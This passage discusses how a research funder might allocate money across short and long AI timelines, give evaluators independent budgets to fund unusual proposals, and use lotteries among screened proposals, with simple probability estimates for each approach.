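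These estimates can override the formula. Suppose the formula's result is to spend $56 million of a $100 million budget on short timelines, but there is only time to use $40 million well. The other $16 million should go to longer timelines or into reserves, even if short timelines are the more important problem.

A committee can easily reject an unusual proposal that one or two of its members would have supported. Reserving some money for members to award independently gives such proposals a better chance. Suppose five evaluators each have an independent 20 percent chance of recognizing that a strange idea is good. If at least three must agree, the idea has about a 6 percent chance of being funded. If each evaluator has a separate budget and can fund it alone, the chance is about 67 percent.

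Separate budgets also let in more bad ideas. If five independent evaluators each have a 5 percent chance of mistakenly funding a bad proposal, the chance that at least one of them funds it is about 23 percent. A funder might therefore give independent evaluators only 10 or 20 percent of its budget. It might also choose evaluators who disagree about timelines, because five budgets will add little if the evaluators all rely on the same few forecasters.

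Another option, which Krakovna mentioned, is to remove the weak proposals and hold a lottery among the rest. A lottery loses little when reviewers can recognize bad proposals but can't reliably rank the good ones, and it gives a chance to ideas that most reviewers dislike. It would be a poor way to choose between an urgent project with an excellent team and one that is merely good enough.
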